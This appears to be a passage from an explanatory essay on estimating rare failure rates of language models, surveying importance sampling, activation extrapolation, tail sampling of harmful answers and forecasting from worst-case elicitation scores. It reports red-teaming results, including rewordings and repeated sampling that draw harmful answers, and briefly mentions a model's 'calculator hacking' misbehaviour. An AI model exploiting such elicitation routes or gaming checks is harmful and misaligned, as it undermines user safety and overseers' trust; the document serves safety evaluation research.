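Suppose the test makes the difficult inputs 100,000 times as common as they normally are, and the model fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate in normal use is one in a million. This estimate is right on average only if the test can include every input that causes a failure. If the test never includes some group of inputs, the estimate leaves out any failures on them, and the result does not show that anything is missing.

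Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the method on three small models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random sequences of tokens drawn from sources such as Python code or Spanish text. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs of each type to find the true probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

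"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find an input that causes the rare output. The main version of activation extrapolation records the activations from $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving $n^2$ artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

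Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary random sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because finding an input that causes a failure can be practically impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. These results cover single tokens and random inputs, which are very different from conversations about headaches.

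For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a method that works in stages. Each stage finds the activations that come closest to producing the target and generates more like them, using a stricter threshold than the stage before. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each threshold, so six stages that each let through 10% give an estimate of one in a million.

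The better method depended on how harmful each kind of mistake was. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful, the staged method beat extrapolation in two of the three models and nearly tied in the other. When underestimates were much more harmful, extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who worries more about false reassurance than about unnecessary checks might therefore prefer extrapolation, even though it is more biased.

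Importance sampling saves the most work when failures cluster. Kim and colleagues made about 100,000 versions of each of nine school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when a fraction in the problem was 2/7. The researchers repeatedly shifted their sampling towards values that had caused failures, then corrected for the shift.

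At best, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with each answer decided by a majority vote of 16 attempts. With four attempts, the reduction on that problem almost disappeared, and for every other combination of model and problem it was at most about 17-fold. Some models didn't fail at all on some problems in a million runs, but their failure rate could still be as high as 5.3 per million, at 99% confidence.

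All these probabilities also depend on which inputs the researchers consider. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers to randomly generated strings of tokens. Their method needs no access to a model's internals and can use as few as 200 runs. But the estimates varied substantially with how the researchers generated the strings, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

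### Rare answers to the same question

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers a message safely once may not do so every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. For each request, they collected one answer in which the model always chose its most likely next token and 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one answer a judge model rated harmful.

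| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge's error rate on OLMo's answers must have been lower, because 2 wrong flags in 100,000 would account for OLMo's entire 17.9%. But it may have made more mistakes on other models' answers.

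Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time by steering the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, a sample that would usually contain no harmful answers without steering. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single questions, without written reasoning.

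Dorman and colleagues find rare outputs without steering. They repeatedly cut off a text, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change in a way that favours unusual texts. They demonstrated this on a small model trained on children's stories, looking for completions that were unusually hard to read.

Small changes in the wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than random variation between answers does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Similarly, testing one emergency message thousands of times could mislead evaluators about how a model would respond if the same emergency were described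 differently.

### Forecasting from the worst scores

A test can also help predict failures that don't occur in it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a given harmful answer. Even when every answer in the test is safe, some questions are more likely than others to produce a harmful one. The paper uses the ten highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

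Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

where the constants $C$ and $c$ come from the ten highest scores. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%.

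The main test used questions that tried to get dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances out of Claude models. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, they were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The smaller and larger sets of questions always came from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when users ask different kinds of questions.

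*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why these forecasts are usually too high. Extending a line fitted to a few of the highest scores tends to overestimate the worst score that occurs, which is the safer mistake. But if the test misses a rare cluster of much worse cases, the forecast can be far too low, because the line was fitted only to ordinary cases.

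One of their experiments shows how easily this can happen. An AI agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. On average, a test set would contain 0.15 of these grids and the larger set about three. The test set therefore has about an 86% chance of containing none, while the larger set has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

To correct this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large pool of cases into a small test set and a larger set, then minimise

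$$\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{Q}_j - Y_j)^2$$

where $Y_j$ is the $j$-th worst score in the larger set, $\hat{Q}_j$ is the forecast of it from the small one, and $w_j$ is a weight. On its own, this objective often made models more predictable by making them worse. The researchers therefore blocked any part of an update that would raise the risk on a case.

One test used a small language model that had to keep a password secret, including from rare prompts optimised to extract it. Training with the new objective reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks made the password about equally safe, but reduced the error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour on other text over 100 times as much. On the grids, the new objective reduced the error 14-fold and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it 15-fold. After a further correction to the forecasts, the reductions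 were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

The researchers created the rare clusters themselves and put examples of them in the training pool. A developer who already has such examples can use the method to forecast similar cases more accurately, but it helps much less if the developer doesn't know the cluster exists.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

If $p_k$ is the share of conversations that belong to kind $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the model fails on that kind, the overall failure rate is

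$$F = \sum_{\text{listed}} p_k f_k + \sum_{\text{unlisted}} p_k f_k$$

Researchers can use importance sampling and forecasting to estimate how often a model fails on a rare kind of input, such as messages involving carbon monoxide, once somebody has thought to test it. These methods mostly can't measure failures in situations nobody has thought of, because researchers have to specify which inputs to consider and what counts as a failure.

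Replaying real conversations can reveal a little more, because users bring up situations that developers haven't thought of. Williams and colleagues also had a model search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, this method would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. But this was a single, fairly common behaviour. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred at a rate of about 0.003%, or 30 per million. If emergencies came up ten times per million, a chatbot could fail in all of them and still be below that rate.

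Developers can at least estimate what share of future cases will be of kinds they haven't seen. As in Feldman's argument, a kind of case with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ cases with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The probability that it is absent from those cases but comes up next is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^n$, which is about $1/n$ times as large if the kind is rare. Adding over all kinds gives the Good–Turing estimate, that the share of future cases from unseen kinds is about the number of kinds seen once, divided by $n$. If people sorted 100,000 messages by type of danger and found 20 types with one message each, about 20 in every 100,000 future messages would involve a type they hadn't seen. They couldn't tell from the estimate what those types are or how much harm they do. The estimate also leaves out any danger they failed to recognise, such as the one in the message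 about the dog that won't get up.

Another approach is to specify only the bad output, not the inputs that might cause it. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs that gives some probability to anything the model might encounter, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output. This could work for an output that is always unacceptable, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. It works less well for emergencies, because advice to take painkillers and rest is fine for most headaches and dangerous only when the headache is a sign of an emergency.

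### What a claim of robust representation would need

To show that a representation is robust, a developer would need evidence that it activates on unfamiliar instances, is separable from other concepts and affects behaviour. For carbon monoxide poisoning, for example, people who haven't seen the training data could write test messages based on reports of real incidents, without naming the gas. If the model recognised the danger in all of 3,000 independent messages, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 0.1%. But if the messages were 100 rewordings of each of 30 situations, and the model got either all or none of each situation's rewordings right, they would amount to only 30 trials, and the limit would be about 10%.

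To show that the representation is separable, the developer would need to test it on a large sample of ordinary messages and on harmless messages that resemble the dangerous ones, such as one about a family with headaches after a long car journey. If ten messages in a million involve the danger, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

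Evidence about the model's behaviour should come from both its answers and its activations. The model should give the right advice in ordinary conversation, across many sampled answers to each message. It should also start missing cases when researchers remove the activation direction that represents the danger, but not when they remove a random direction. The developer could state an expected failure rate before release and compare it with the rate in real conversations afterwards, as Williams and colleagues propose.

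A test result would apply only to the kinds of situation the test messages came from. A model that passed with messages about boilers and car exhausts might still miss the danger of carbon monoxide when someone brings a barbecue into a tent to keep warm.
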